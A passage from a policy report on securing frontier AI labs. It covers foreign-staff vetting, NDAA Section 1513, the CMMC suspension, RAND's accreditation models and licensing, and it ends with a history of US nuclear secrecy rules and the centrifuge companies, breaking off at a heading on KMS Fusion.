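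Restrictions on foreign staff affect AI labs more than most defense contractors. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, as of July 2023, roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure is an upper bound on the share affected, because it includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Individual labs do not publish figures. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of researchers with papers at top AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had earned their first degrees in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

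In June 2026 the government showed that it could restrict foreign staff without using security clearances. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to release its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, in the United States or abroad. Fortune (2026) reported that this included the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

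The department withdrew the order on June 30. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the withdrawal also covered "deemed exports", or releases of technology to foreigners inside the United States. Just Security notes that the decision applied only to those models, so the government could act the same way against another lab. It also cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but left the idea out of that month's executive order because the industry objected.

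### Clearances or tailored checks

Mitch and colleagues describe two ways for the government to help labs check their staff. One is to grant full clearances to selected employees, mainly so that agencies could share classified warnings about threats. This allows the closest cooperation, but the employees would have to read the warnings in a SCIF and could not pass them on to colleagues without clearances. The cleared employees would also have to be citizens, with few exceptions.

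Alternatively, the government could screen lab employees without clearing them, as it already does for transportation workers. Federal officials check port workers, for example, against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. This kind of check is quicker than a clearance investigation and can include non-citizens. It would also miss more, because a researcher recently recruited by a foreign intelligence service would probably have no criminal record and appear on no watch list.

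Labs have asked for the first kind of help. In its March 2025 recommendations for the White House's AI Action Plan, Anthropic called for faster security clearances for people in the industry so that they could work more easily with the intelligence agencies. At the end of 2025 contractors were still waiting months for Top Secret clearances. The White House memorandum of June 2026 offers "willing" companies help with "personnel vetting", which could mean either kind of help. It makes no promise about the speed of clearances.

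Gekker and colleagues interviewed more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research to compile a list of AI security priorities. The list includes personnel vetting adapted for sensitive AI, but it did not rank in the top ten for importance. The experts ranked information sharing and protected computing hardware higher.

### Five tiers of staff

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose rules for buildings and networks borrow from government practice, also contains a private substitute for clearances. It sorts employees into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access they have to a lab's protected models and critical infrastructure. The checks get stricter at each level:

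| | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Baseline checks | Verified interviews with the employee and with references |
| Monitoring | Periodic checks | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems |
| Obligations | A standard nondisclosure agreement | Special rules for handling the models, and restrictions after leaving the company |
| Entry to protected areas | Only with an escort | Without an escort, but always in pairs |

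Critical operations on protected models need approval from two people, whatever their level, because a careful background check can clear someone who later turns. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI both held high clearances while they spied for Moscow.

The SL5 task force calls its system the closest a private company can get to government clearances, and asks for evidence on whether it is strong enough. A lab cannot search intelligence files for a job applicant's name or compel a foreign bank to hand over records. The task force suggests that labs may eventually need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new laws to involve the government.

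Just Security proposes a similar scale for foreign employees. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists. Staff who query unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or hacking, would face questions about regular travel to certain countries, business ties there and contact with those countries' governments. The few who could copy raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face a review based on the government's clearance guidelines, with continuous vetting afterward. A written technology control plan would record who may see what, and the lab would log the inputs and outputs of its internal models. Defense and semiconductor companies have used technology control plans for decades to employ foreigners around controlled technology.

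### Objections to stricter vetting

Critics worry most about losing talent. Simon (2026) argues in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, that excluding people by nationality would shrink American research capacity, send researchers elsewhere and speed up China's efforts to do without the United States. The Federation of American Scientists adds that scientists who lose federal grants on security grounds keep their ideas and have a reason to seek other funding, in rare cases from a hostile government. A researcher whom a lab rejects could do the same.

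Supporters of vetting reply that strict checks need to cover only a few jobs. Just Security, for example, would bar Chinese nationals from tests that try to draw weapons designs from a model, but not from work on frontier models in general. This reply works for checks that a lab designs itself but is much weaker for classified work, because the citizenship rule applies regardless of how trustworthy a person is or how little of the project they would see.

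Citizens waiting for clearances and foreigners waiting for export licenses both face delays. A foreign employee who needs a license must stay away from the controlled work until it arrives, and each application covers one person. Existing exceptions help nationals of some partner countries but not those of China, the largest foreign source of top AI researchers. Labs can shorten the wait for citizens by applying for clearance before a new employee starts, provided the person has accepted a written offer and will begin within 45 days of being cleared. For foreigners, the main remedy is again to limit how many jobs need a license.

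Privacy law complicates checks that labs run themselves. Under a California law on investigative reports, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that such rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because companies do not want to show candidates a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give labs only a recommendation, or that Congress override the state rules for a few defined roles.

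That secrecy would protect the government's sources but leave candidates worse off. A contractor employee who loses a clearance can see a formal statement of the case and appeal the decision. A researcher who lost a job offer because of a confidential recommendation might never learn why. The clearance process also allows a contractor to review an applicant's government questionnaire only to check that it is complete. Labs would have to write comparable limits into their own programs.

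Mistakes are the other danger. Marine Corps Times described errors in a House Republican report on research ties with China that staff had prepared with the help of AI. The report named a Chinese state laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. Marine Corps Times compared such errors to the human errors behind earlier, inaccurate charges against researchers.

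Even an accurate check produces many false alarms when spies are rare. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, four of whom secretly work for a foreign government, and a check catches three of the four but wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. It would flag 43 people, 40 of them innocent. If the lab ran the same check only on the 100 people who can reach the raw weights, it would wrongly flag about two. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any imperfect check, which is a good reason to concentrate on the most sensitive jobs. For the same reason, a flagged employee should get an interview, a chance to answer and a decision by a person before losing access.

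## Legal ways to accredit companies that hold no state secrets

The clearance system, including its rules on foreign owners and staff, applies to companies because they need access to classified information. A lab that trains its own model on its own data has no such need, so DCSA has no grounds to clear it. The government can still set security terms as a condition of buying the lab's AI or giving it help it wants, or Congress can pass a law requiring such terms. Officials could also try to classify the research itself, as they once did with private nuclear work.

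| Route | Legal basis | Who it covers | How a company can stay out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security terms in Pentagon contracts | Section 1513 of the defense act for fiscal 2026 | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon | Sell no AI to the Pentagon | Law, but with no deadline for the rules |
| Authorization for all federal buyers | White House budget guidance and procurement rules | Companies that sell AI to federal agencies | Sell no AI to the government | Proposal |
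| Industry certification | An agreement among companies | Companies that join | Not join | Proposal |
| Guidance and technical help | Section 6601 of the same act and a June 2026 presidential memorandum | Any developer that wants it | Ignore it | Available in principle, and voluntary |
| Critical infrastructure status | A 2001 statute and presidential policy | Industries and companies that officials designate | It often can't, but most of the duties are voluntary | The 2024 list of sectors has no separate entry for AI |
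| Mandatory standards or licenses | A new act of Congress | Every developer above a threshold | Stay below the threshold | Proposal |

Only a statute could bind a lab that wants nothing from the government. State laws already do so in a limited way. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights, though no official certifies that the protection is good enough. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) thought Congress might use this year's defense bill to try again to override state AI laws.

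### Security as a term of sale

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year to set defense policy, and the act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1513, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces in full, requires the Pentagon to write a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI it acquires, and then to change its procurement rules so that contractors have to follow those standards.

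Under the section, "covered" technology means an AI system that the Pentagon acquires, plus "all associated components" of its development and deployment. Congress listed the source code, model weights, training data, details of methods and algorithms, and software used to evaluate the system. A covered entity is a company with a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host any of this technology.

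A facility clearance protects information that the government gives to a company. Section 1513 would protect what the company made for itself, if the Pentagon buys the product. For the lab with one Navy contract, the two regimes compare roughly like this:

| Part of the lab | Facility clearance | Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|
| The copy of the model adapted on Secret reports | Probably classified | Covered |
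| The original weights from which the lab made the copy | No new protection | Probably covered |
| Training code and methods behind the model | No new protection | Covered |
| An unreleased successor model | No new protection | Not covered, except for code and methods that it shares with the Navy's model |
| A cloud company that hosts the Navy's copy under its own Pentagon agreement | Needs its own clearance if it has access to Secret data | Covered |
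| A cloud company that only rents the lab chips for commercial training | No new protection | Unclear, because it has no agreement with the Pentagon |

The second row depends on how the Pentagon reads the word "acquired", which Congress did not define. If the Navy pays for a copy of the model, the original weights are clearly a component of its development. If an office only buys subscriptions to a chatbot, the company could argue that the Pentagon has acquired a service, not an AI system. A narrow reading would exclude many of the ordinary ways agencies use commercial models.

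Contracts usually extend security duties to subcontractors, and the Pentagon could use this approach to reach the cloud company in the last row. The phrase "other agreement" also matters because the Pentagon's $200 million deal with OpenAI in June 2025 was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible arrangement for prototypes that is mostly exempt from ordinary procurement rules. Congress allowed for this by letting the Pentagon amend those rules "or take other similar action".

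### The strictest tier

The framework must match security to the risk that someone steals or tampers with the AI. It must prioritize the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". The law defines national security systems as government computer systems used for intelligence, codebreaking, military command or weapons, or for handling classified information.

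Rules "similar" to those for national security systems would not make the weights classified, so the lab's researchers would not need clearances and the lab could keep selling the model. But those rules are much tougher than the ones most commercial networks face. A lab that put its main training cluster under such rules would run into the gaps that the Foundation for American Innovation found in the federal catalogue of controls. Congress anticipated some of this and allowed special components for highly capable AI, though it wanted any extra requirements to work for all the Pentagon's software where feasible.

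The section barely covers a lab's own staff. Its list of required topics includes insider threats, but only as risks to and from the Pentagon's workforce. The Pentagon could add rules on contractors' employees, since the list is not exhaustive. Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas proposed a weaker amendment to the fiscal 2027 bill that would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance to its AI contractors on insider threats and espionage. The House adopted it in July 2026, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of amendments to the bill.

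A lab that dislikes the terms can decline Pentagon business. It could also sell the Pentagon an older or smaller model instead of its newest one, although the terms would still cover any methods the two models shared. The Pentagon has reason to resist this because its leaders want the most advanced models soon after release.

### Security against speed

Congress required the Pentagon to weigh the harm of slowing AI development and deployment against the new rules' benefit in reducing security risks. The Pentagon must also tailor the rules narrowly to each company's technology and to the task involved, so a company that only stores a model might face fewer requirements than one that trains it.

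The clause gives officials wide discretion to be lenient. Basumallik and colleagues expect Pentagon leaders to favor speed and argue that Congress may have to press them for a serious analysis. They cite the AI strategy memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026, which included the phrase "speed wins". The memo also accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment" as smaller than the risks of moving too slowly.

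Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, sees less conflict over security than over other kinds of AI safety. Hegseth included secure use in his definition of responsible AI, and the theft of a military model would help the rivals the Pentagon wants to outpace. On this view, the Pentagon has its own reasons to protect model weights, whatever it thinks of safety testing.

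Both readings could be right. An official can want model weights protected from theft and still refuse to delay a model for a year while a contractor rebuilds a data center. The clause lets the Pentagon decide whether to accept such a delay, and the statute sets no minimum for the strictest tier beyond comparing it with national security systems.

The law firm Crowell & Moring suggests in *CMMC for AI?* (2026) that the rules may become a de facto standard for AI outside defense because the Pentagon buys so much. This is plausible, since a lab that secures its original model weights for the Navy also secures them for its other customers, and keeping an unguarded version as well would defeat the purpose. The effect would be weaker if most labs negotiated exceptions.

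### CMMC and its suspension

Congress told the Pentagon to build the framework, as far as feasible, on existing ones, and named CMMC as an example. CMMC already lets the Pentagon make a security standard a condition of a contract. It has three levels:

| Level | Information it protects | Requirements | Who checks, as designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 basic safeguards | The company, every year |
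| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 requirements from the federal standard SP 800-171 | The company or a licensed private assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled unclassified information in programs that skilled state hackers may target | The same 110, plus 24 more | Pentagon assessors, every three years |

The Pentagon planned to introduce the scheme in phases. Phase I began in November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase II, due on November 10, 2026, would have required outside assessments for much more Level 2 work.

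On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, suspended CMMC Phase II and ordered a 60-day review. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that Under Secretary Michael Duffey told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments for Levels 2 and 3 from solicitations and existing contracts. For now, officers may require only self-assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

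Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026) reports that the Pentagon called CMMC in its current form "structurally incompatible" with its need to expand the defense industry quickly. That objection would apply at least as strongly to AI companies, which the Pentagon is trying hard to attract.

Contractors must still meet the underlying requirements, post their scores and report cyber incidents. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) warns that they also remain liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. That could include a lab that exaggerated its security to win a contract. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

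The threat works only if someone discovers the exaggeration. A Section 1513 framework that relied on self-assessment would repeat the arrangement CMMC was supposed to replace. A task force had until mid-September 2026 to recommend changes. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed grants to help small businesses and nontraditional contractors pay for Level 2 certification, which suggests at least some senators want outside checks to continue.

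CMMC would be a weak base for the strictest tier even if the Pentagon restored it in full. RAND places CMMC's highest level only at SL3, whereas national security systems must withstand foreign intelligence services.

### Progress on the Section 1513 rules

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the procurement rules. Congress asked for an implementation plan with timelines and milestones, and for a status update within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. The update goes to the congressional defense committees, and the Pentagon is not required to publish it.

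The Pentagon took until the autumn of 2025 to finish the rules for CMMC, which Crowell & Moring trace to a provision in the defense act for fiscal 2020. At that pace, the Section 1513 rules would arrive in late 2031, two or three years after the SL5 task force's target date for labs. The Pentagon could move faster, since it can borrow from existing standards and would have far fewer companies to deal with, but the cost-benefit clause and the CMMC review could slow it down.

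Two related provisions have deadlines, but they concern the Pentagon's own use of AI more than the security of labs. Section 1512 calls for a Pentagon-wide policy on the cybersecurity of its AI systems, against dangers such as poisoned data and unauthorized access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A review of current practices and gaps was due to Congress by August 31, 2026, according to *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner.

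Section 1533 creates a team to assess the AI models that the Pentagon uses. The team must finish its assessment method by June 2027 and assess major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and that systems used only for research and testing don't count. A very powerful model that a small group uses for sensitive work could therefore be exempt from mandatory assessment. The team may set security requirements for models, but it can approve a model without anyone inspecting the lab that trained it.

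### RAND's four models

Section 1513 covers one department's suppliers. Mitch and colleagues at RAND set out four ways to cover the industry more broadly, the first three of which would check companies against common standards:

| | Government-enforced standards | Authorization for federal use | Industry certification | Self-regulation with government help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | New act of Congress | Budget-office guidance, written into procurement rules | Agreement among companies | None |
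| Who runs it | A new institute in the Commerce Department | An extension of FedRAMP | An industry consortium | Each company |
| How anyone checks | Audits, inspections, quarterly risk reports and government hacking tests | Outside assessors and regular vulnerability scans | Outside assessors, regular vulnerability scans and a review committee | Each company decides |
| What happens after a failure | Rising penalties, suspension of operations and public disclosure | Loss of the authorization | Loss of the certificate and public disclosure | No formal penalty |
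| RAND's rating for security | High | Medium | Medium-low | Low |
| RAND's rating for likely compliance | High | Medium | Medium-low | Low |
| Burden on industry | Heavy | Moderate | Light | Light |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments. They give a sensible ranking of the accreditation models, but can't be used to estimate how much harder any of the models would make it to steal weights.

Under government-enforced standards, a developer would register its model and assess its own security, and officials would place it in a tier according to risk. The developer would then submit a security plan for approval and inspection, with audits and reports afterward. RAND thinks this approach has the best chance of defending against foreign states, because it would cover every high-risk developer, including those that never sell to the government. Government teams would also try to break in,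 which would give regulators an independent way to check a company's claims. Congress would have to write inspection powers that satisfy the Fourth Amendment.

The authorization model needs no new statute, so a president could start it sooner. Developers would qualify for a high, medium or low tier depending on the sensitivity of the government data involved and the effect of the model's use. Section 1513 instead bases its tiers on the danger if someone steals or alters the AI. Under the authorization model, a lab with a very capable AI could face light requirements if agencies used it only to summarize public documents, even though a thief would get the same weights whatever the agencies used it for.

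The more developers need federal business, the stricter the requirements could be. A company that earned a small part of its revenue from agencies would lose little by giving up that business.

AI labs have no strong reason to join an industry certification program. Merchants follow the payment-card industry's security rules largely because the card companies can penalize them through their banks or stop accepting their transactions. No one has equivalent power over AI labs, although large customers, insurers or cloud companies could gain it by refusing to deal with uncertified labs. RAND expects a voluntary program to set easier requirements to attract members, but thinks companies might follow rules more sincerely if they helped write them.

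RAND says the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think frontier AI is. If it could cause catastrophic harm, the heavier burden of government standards may be justified. Policymakers who see a more moderate danger would favor industry certification or voluntary partnerships. The same disagreement appears in Section 1513, where Congress asked officials to weigh the danger against the burden case by case.

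### Guidance without a certificate

The fiscal 2026 defense act also contains that year's intelligence authorization, and Section 6601 directs the NSA to write security guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. The guidance must identify weak points in cybersecurity and the AI supply chain. Members of Congress had promoted the idea in 2025 as an "AI security playbook". Kraus identifies the NSA's AI Security Center as the office responsible. Congress gave the center a statutory basis in the previous year's defense act.

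The NSA is well placed to write the playbook because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. It can describe methods that a private consultant may never have seen. A lab would not need a sponsor to follow the playbook, and nobody would inspect or certify the lab. But if the best advice depended on classified sources, the agency would have to leave it out or restrict it to cleared staff.

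Voluntary guidance can later become binding. Pentagon officials could copy parts of the playbook into the Section 1513 framework, and an insurer or a court might ask why a lab that suffered a theft had not followed the playbook. The NSA would then have shaped the standard without regulating anyone itself.

RAND's fourth model includes help beyond guidance, such as shared intelligence, government hacking tests and access to personnel vetting programs. The White House memorandum of June 2026 offers some of this help to "willing" companies. Companies that share information with the government now face more legal risk, because a 2015 law protecting those that gave it technical details of cyber threats expired on January 30, 2026. In April, the Congressional Research Service reported that Congress was still considering whether to renew the law.

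### Critical infrastructure status

Some people who want closer protection for labs propose treating frontier AI as critical infrastructure, like power grids and hospitals. A 2001 statute defines the term as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would debilitate security, the economy, or public health or safety. An April 2024 presidential memorandum lists 16 sectors and assigns a federal agency to each. President Trump ordered a review of the memorandum in March 2025.

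AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but a lab may already belong to one, such as information technology or, if it has a Pentagon contract, the defense industrial base. A separate AI sector would give labs one agency to deal with and a formal council for joint planning. It could also make it easier for the Department of Homeland Security to approve labs to receive classified threat warnings, through a program that does not count as a facility clearance.

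Critical infrastructure status does not itself create security standards or a right to inspect. Rules for chemical plants and pipelines rested on other laws, and most cooperation within the sectors is voluntary. However, a 2022 statute provides for companies in these sectors to report serious cyber incidents to the government within 72 hours, so designation could give some labs a new reporting duty.

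The legal definition also fits model theft poorly, because it depends on what would happen if a system stopped working, and a stolen model keeps working for its owner. Designation therefore makes the most sense as protection against sabotage, or in a future where hospitals and banks could not operate without a particular AI service. It is less suited to a secret research model with no outside users, even though that model could be the lab's most valuable file.

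A 2013 executive order on cybersecurity shows another difficulty. It lets officials list companies where a cyberattack could have catastrophic effects, but it excludes commercial information technology products and consumer information technology services. That exclusion would probably keep a public chatbot off the list. Companies can ask officials to reconsider a listing but can't simply withdraw.

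Britain took a narrower approach in September 2024, when it designated data centers as critical national infrastructure. The government promised operators more support in emergencies and better access to its security agencies. The designation covers the data center where a lab rents chips, regardless of the tenant, but leaves the model's security to the lab.

### Licensing in stages

A license would let the government stop a lab before it acted. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain capability level and be able to withdraw the license. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body that September. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would instead bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in an Energy Department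 testing program. Congress has not created a general licensing system for AI, and the June 2026 executive order on early access to models disclaims one.

Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for licensing in stages. Traditionally, a company needed one permit to build a reactor and a second license to run it, so officials could object to a design before anyone poured concrete. For an AI lab, the stages might look like this:

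| Before the lab | Officials might check | Reason to check then |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a data center | Walls, cabling, shielding and the choice of site | These cost the most to change later |
| Starts a very large training run | Networks, staff vetting and protection of checkpoints | A thief can copy an unfinished model as soon as the first checkpoint exists |
| Uses the model widely inside the company | Access to the weights and monitoring of what the model does | The model can cause damage before any customer sees it |
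| Releases the model | Limits on customers' access and resistance to attack through the public service | Outsiders can now probe it |

The table is an illustration, and a law could use fewer stages. The first two stages deal mainly with theft and would suit an accreditation system. The later stages involve the model's behavior, which researchers have no settled way to test. A law that stopped at the second stage could protect model weights without giving officials a say over releases.

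Even the early stages would be hard to write. Nobody knows before training how capable a model will be, so officials would have to set the threshold by computing power or cost. Better algorithms would then let developers train more capable models below it. The NIST draft on AI data centers contains no pass mark, and the SL5 standard is unfinished. Without an agreed test, officials could delay good applications or approve bad ones.

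Licensing delays are a bigger worry for AI than for reactors. A new reactor can run for decades, but a frontier model may be replaced within months, so a license that took a year would often arrive too late to be useful. Small labs might also give up if they couldn't afford the lawyers and consultants that large labs could. RAND raises the same concern about strict standards in general. A two-stage license limited to the few largest clusters would avoid much of this problem, because most developers would never need one.

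A lab could avoid accreditation by training below the threshold or moving abroad. Congress could make moving abroad less attractive by also requiring a license to sell the model in the United States, but that would bring officials closer to controlling releases.

### The secure data center program and the 2027 defense bill

In June 2026 Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana proposed building the kind of facility the standards describe. Her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Houchin, 2026) would have had the Pentagon construct, prototype and test highly secure data centers able to resist attacks by foreign states, in consultation with the NSA and the Commerce Department's center for AI standards.

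The program would have tested devices that only run finished models and make it hard to extract or alter the weights. These devices would have checked, in some cases cryptographically, that they were running only approved work. The Pentagon would also have estimated the cost of building secure data centers and converting existing ones, and reported to Congress within a year. In August, RAND published a similar design for running finished models and called for prototypes.

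The proposal placed no duties on labs and specified no funding amount. It would have helped labs indirectly by giving accrediting officials a tested building to compare with a lab's plans. It would also have replaced some guesses about cost with real figures, which the Pentagon needs for the Section 1513 cost-benefit analysis.

The House adopted a much smaller version. The House Republican Cloakroom describes Houchin's amendment No. 161 as an assessment of existing security frameworks and tools for AI data centers, focused on espionage by foreign states. The amendment appears to be what remained of the June program. The assessment could find gaps in the standards, but without a prototype it could not show whether a proposed fix works. The House passed its version of the bill in July, as the House Republican Conference announced in *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal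 of Freedom* (2026).

Houchin's June text would have put the program in Title II, which deals with research and testing. Title II of the final bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has no such section, though negotiators could have moved it to another title. Section 234 contains a narrower pilot on automated data security tools for AI systems. Such tools typically find where an organization keeps sensitive data and who can reach it. They could help an agency notice an exposed copy of a model, but they don't protect against weak walls or a bribed engineer.

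The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the FY2027 National Defense Authorization Act on December 8, 2026. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reports that the Senate, unlike the House, wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including money to keep the government open. The bill has not yet become law, but some version is likely to, since Congress has passed a defense authorization every year since 1961.

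The Senate committee's earlier version also included Pentagon-wide security standards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and a plan for private data centers on military bases. Bases already have fences, guards and controlled gates. As landlord, the Pentagon could also write security terms into the lease, even for a tenant that never handles a classified document.

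## When the state put private nuclear research under secrecy rules

Buying conditions, technical guidance and even licenses would leave a lab free to publish or sell its research. Congress went further with nuclear science. Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, a nuclear discovery can be a state secret even if a company made it with its own money.

### Secret from the moment of creation

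Scientists started American nuclear secrecy before the government took an interest. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how, in early 1940, Leo Szilard and other physicists began withholding papers that might have helped Germany build a bomb. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough. When the physicists raised the matter with a government committee that April, an admiral suggested that they impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, because the government would do nothing.

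After the war, Congress set the secrecy rules. An early draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have restricted technology but left basic science free. Lawmakers could not separate the two, and one witness told them that scientific knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". The final act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. The act put this information under a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and required a clearance for access.

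Restricted Data differs from other classified information in two ways. Anything that fits the definition is "born classified", meaning it is secret from its creation without an official having to classify it. It can also be information that the government neither owns nor paid for. A private inventor may lawfully create Restricted Data but may not share it without authorization, and Quist points out that an inventor without a clearance might not even be allowed to keep it.

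In practice the government has softened the rule. It lets researchers work openly on uranium enrichment methods other than the two best-known ones until a method shows a "reasonable potential" for separating useful quantities. Since 1998, federal regulations have allowed only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to rule, personally and in writing, that privately generated information is Restricted Data. The first such ruling, in June 2001, concerned SILEX, a laser enrichment process developed by an Australian company.

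The government has almost never had to enforce the rule in court. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the AEC's request and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. Only *The Progressive* refused such a request, over a hydrogen bomb article it planned to publish in 1979. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after much the same information appeared elsewhere. Higher courts therefore never decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own ideas secret from birth.

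### Access permits

In its early years the AEC shared Restricted Data with companies almost entirely for defense work. It began admitting industrial study teams in 1951 and had 18 of them by the end of 1954. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 encouraged companies to build commercial reactors but did not expressly let them see Restricted Data for commercial purposes. The AEC solved this problem by setting up an access permit program on April 20, 1955.

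A permit gave a company access to Restricted Data on civilian uses of atomic energy "for use in his business, trade or profession". To get most Confidential data, a company only had to apply and show a potential use for it. Its staff needed clearances, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) created the lighter L clearance for people who would see only Confidential data. By July 1956, requests for classified information useful to industry were still rising, according to the AEC's *12th report*.

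The present version of the rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.725.6*, bars permit holders from getting Top Secret information or data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. The government also wanted royalties. According to the minutes of an Atomic Energy Commission meeting, a private company selling enrichment services would pay 3 percent of its revenue from the commission's technology.

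Unlike a facility clearance, a permit needed no sponsor, so a company could apply for its own commercial reasons. A similar permit would suit an AI lab that wanted classified advice on foreign hackers but had no government contract. The drawback was that the AEC could later decide it no longer wanted private companies in the field.

### The centrifuge companies

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, so nearly all users have to enrich it. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium gas at high speed. The heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, and the machine draws off the lighter gas near the center. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links many together. The same kind of plant can produce reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, bomb material.

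In the 1950s the United States enriched uranium in enormous plants that would have been very hard to hide. The gas centrifuge threatened to make enrichment easier to conceal. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had developed a small centrifuge in the Soviet Union, repeated the work at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. Waters (2003) reports in *The American Gas Centrifuge* that Zippe's rotor was 13 inches long and used less than 10 watts. AEC studies warned that it would "not be too difficult" to build a secret centrifuge plant, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). In 1960 the United States reached an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep the technology secret.

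The AEC hired Union Carbide, which already ran its enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, to develop the centrifuge, and added a second contractor a year later. Other companies wanted to develop centrifuges for their own business. The AEC gave four of them access permits, then asked them in the mid-to-late 1960s to stop, and all four complied. They had little choice, although Quist calls this a request. They depended on AEC data, and their own findings were also Restricted Data, which they could not freely publish, license or show to investors.

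The AEC's fear was reasonable. A RAND memorandum on centrifuges explained that reactor fuel would soon be widely available and that a country could enrich it further for weapons with relatively little effort. Each company with its own design also meant more people who knew how the machines worked. But the four companies lost the chance to enter a new industry, while the AEC's contractors continued their work. Waters reports that in less than ten years those contractors made machines 100 times as productive as Zippe's.

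In 1973 a news report in the magazine of the American Institute of Physics said that the government had reversed this policy about two years earlier and now wanted private industry to take responsibility for new enrichment capacity. Companies were slow to do so. In 1977 President Carter chose to build a government centrifuge plant in Ohio, for which Boeing, Goodyear Aerospace and Garrett made machines to a government design. The government abandoned the plant in 1985 after building two of its six planned process buildings. In 1999 USEC, an enrichment company the government had sold to investors the year before, set out to revive the technology.

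Today the two leading enrichment companies are French and British-Dutch-German, and governments own all or much of both, according to the Breakthrough Journal's *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)*. The stop order alone doesn't explain this. Waters attributes the 1985 decision to falling demand, a worldwide glut of enrichment capacity and the promise of a new laser process. These had little to do with secrecy, and a private American industry might have failed for the same reasons.

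Secrecy did not stop the technology from spreading either. Burr, in *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*, notes that the 1960 understanding could not stop A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, from stealing centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s. The technology later reached Iran and North Korea. The American order had removed four possible sources of a leak, but Khan's theft was beyond the reach of American law.

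Ownership of the knowledge was also hard to settle. Wellerstein (2012), in *More on Centrifuge History*, recommends John Krige's work on American and British centrifuge dealings in the mid-to-late 1960s, which describes the resulting knowledge as "hybrid knowledge" because engineers in several countries had contributed to it. An AI lab that mixed its own research with classified government advice might similarly struggle to prove later which ideas it was free to sell.

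### KMS Fusion

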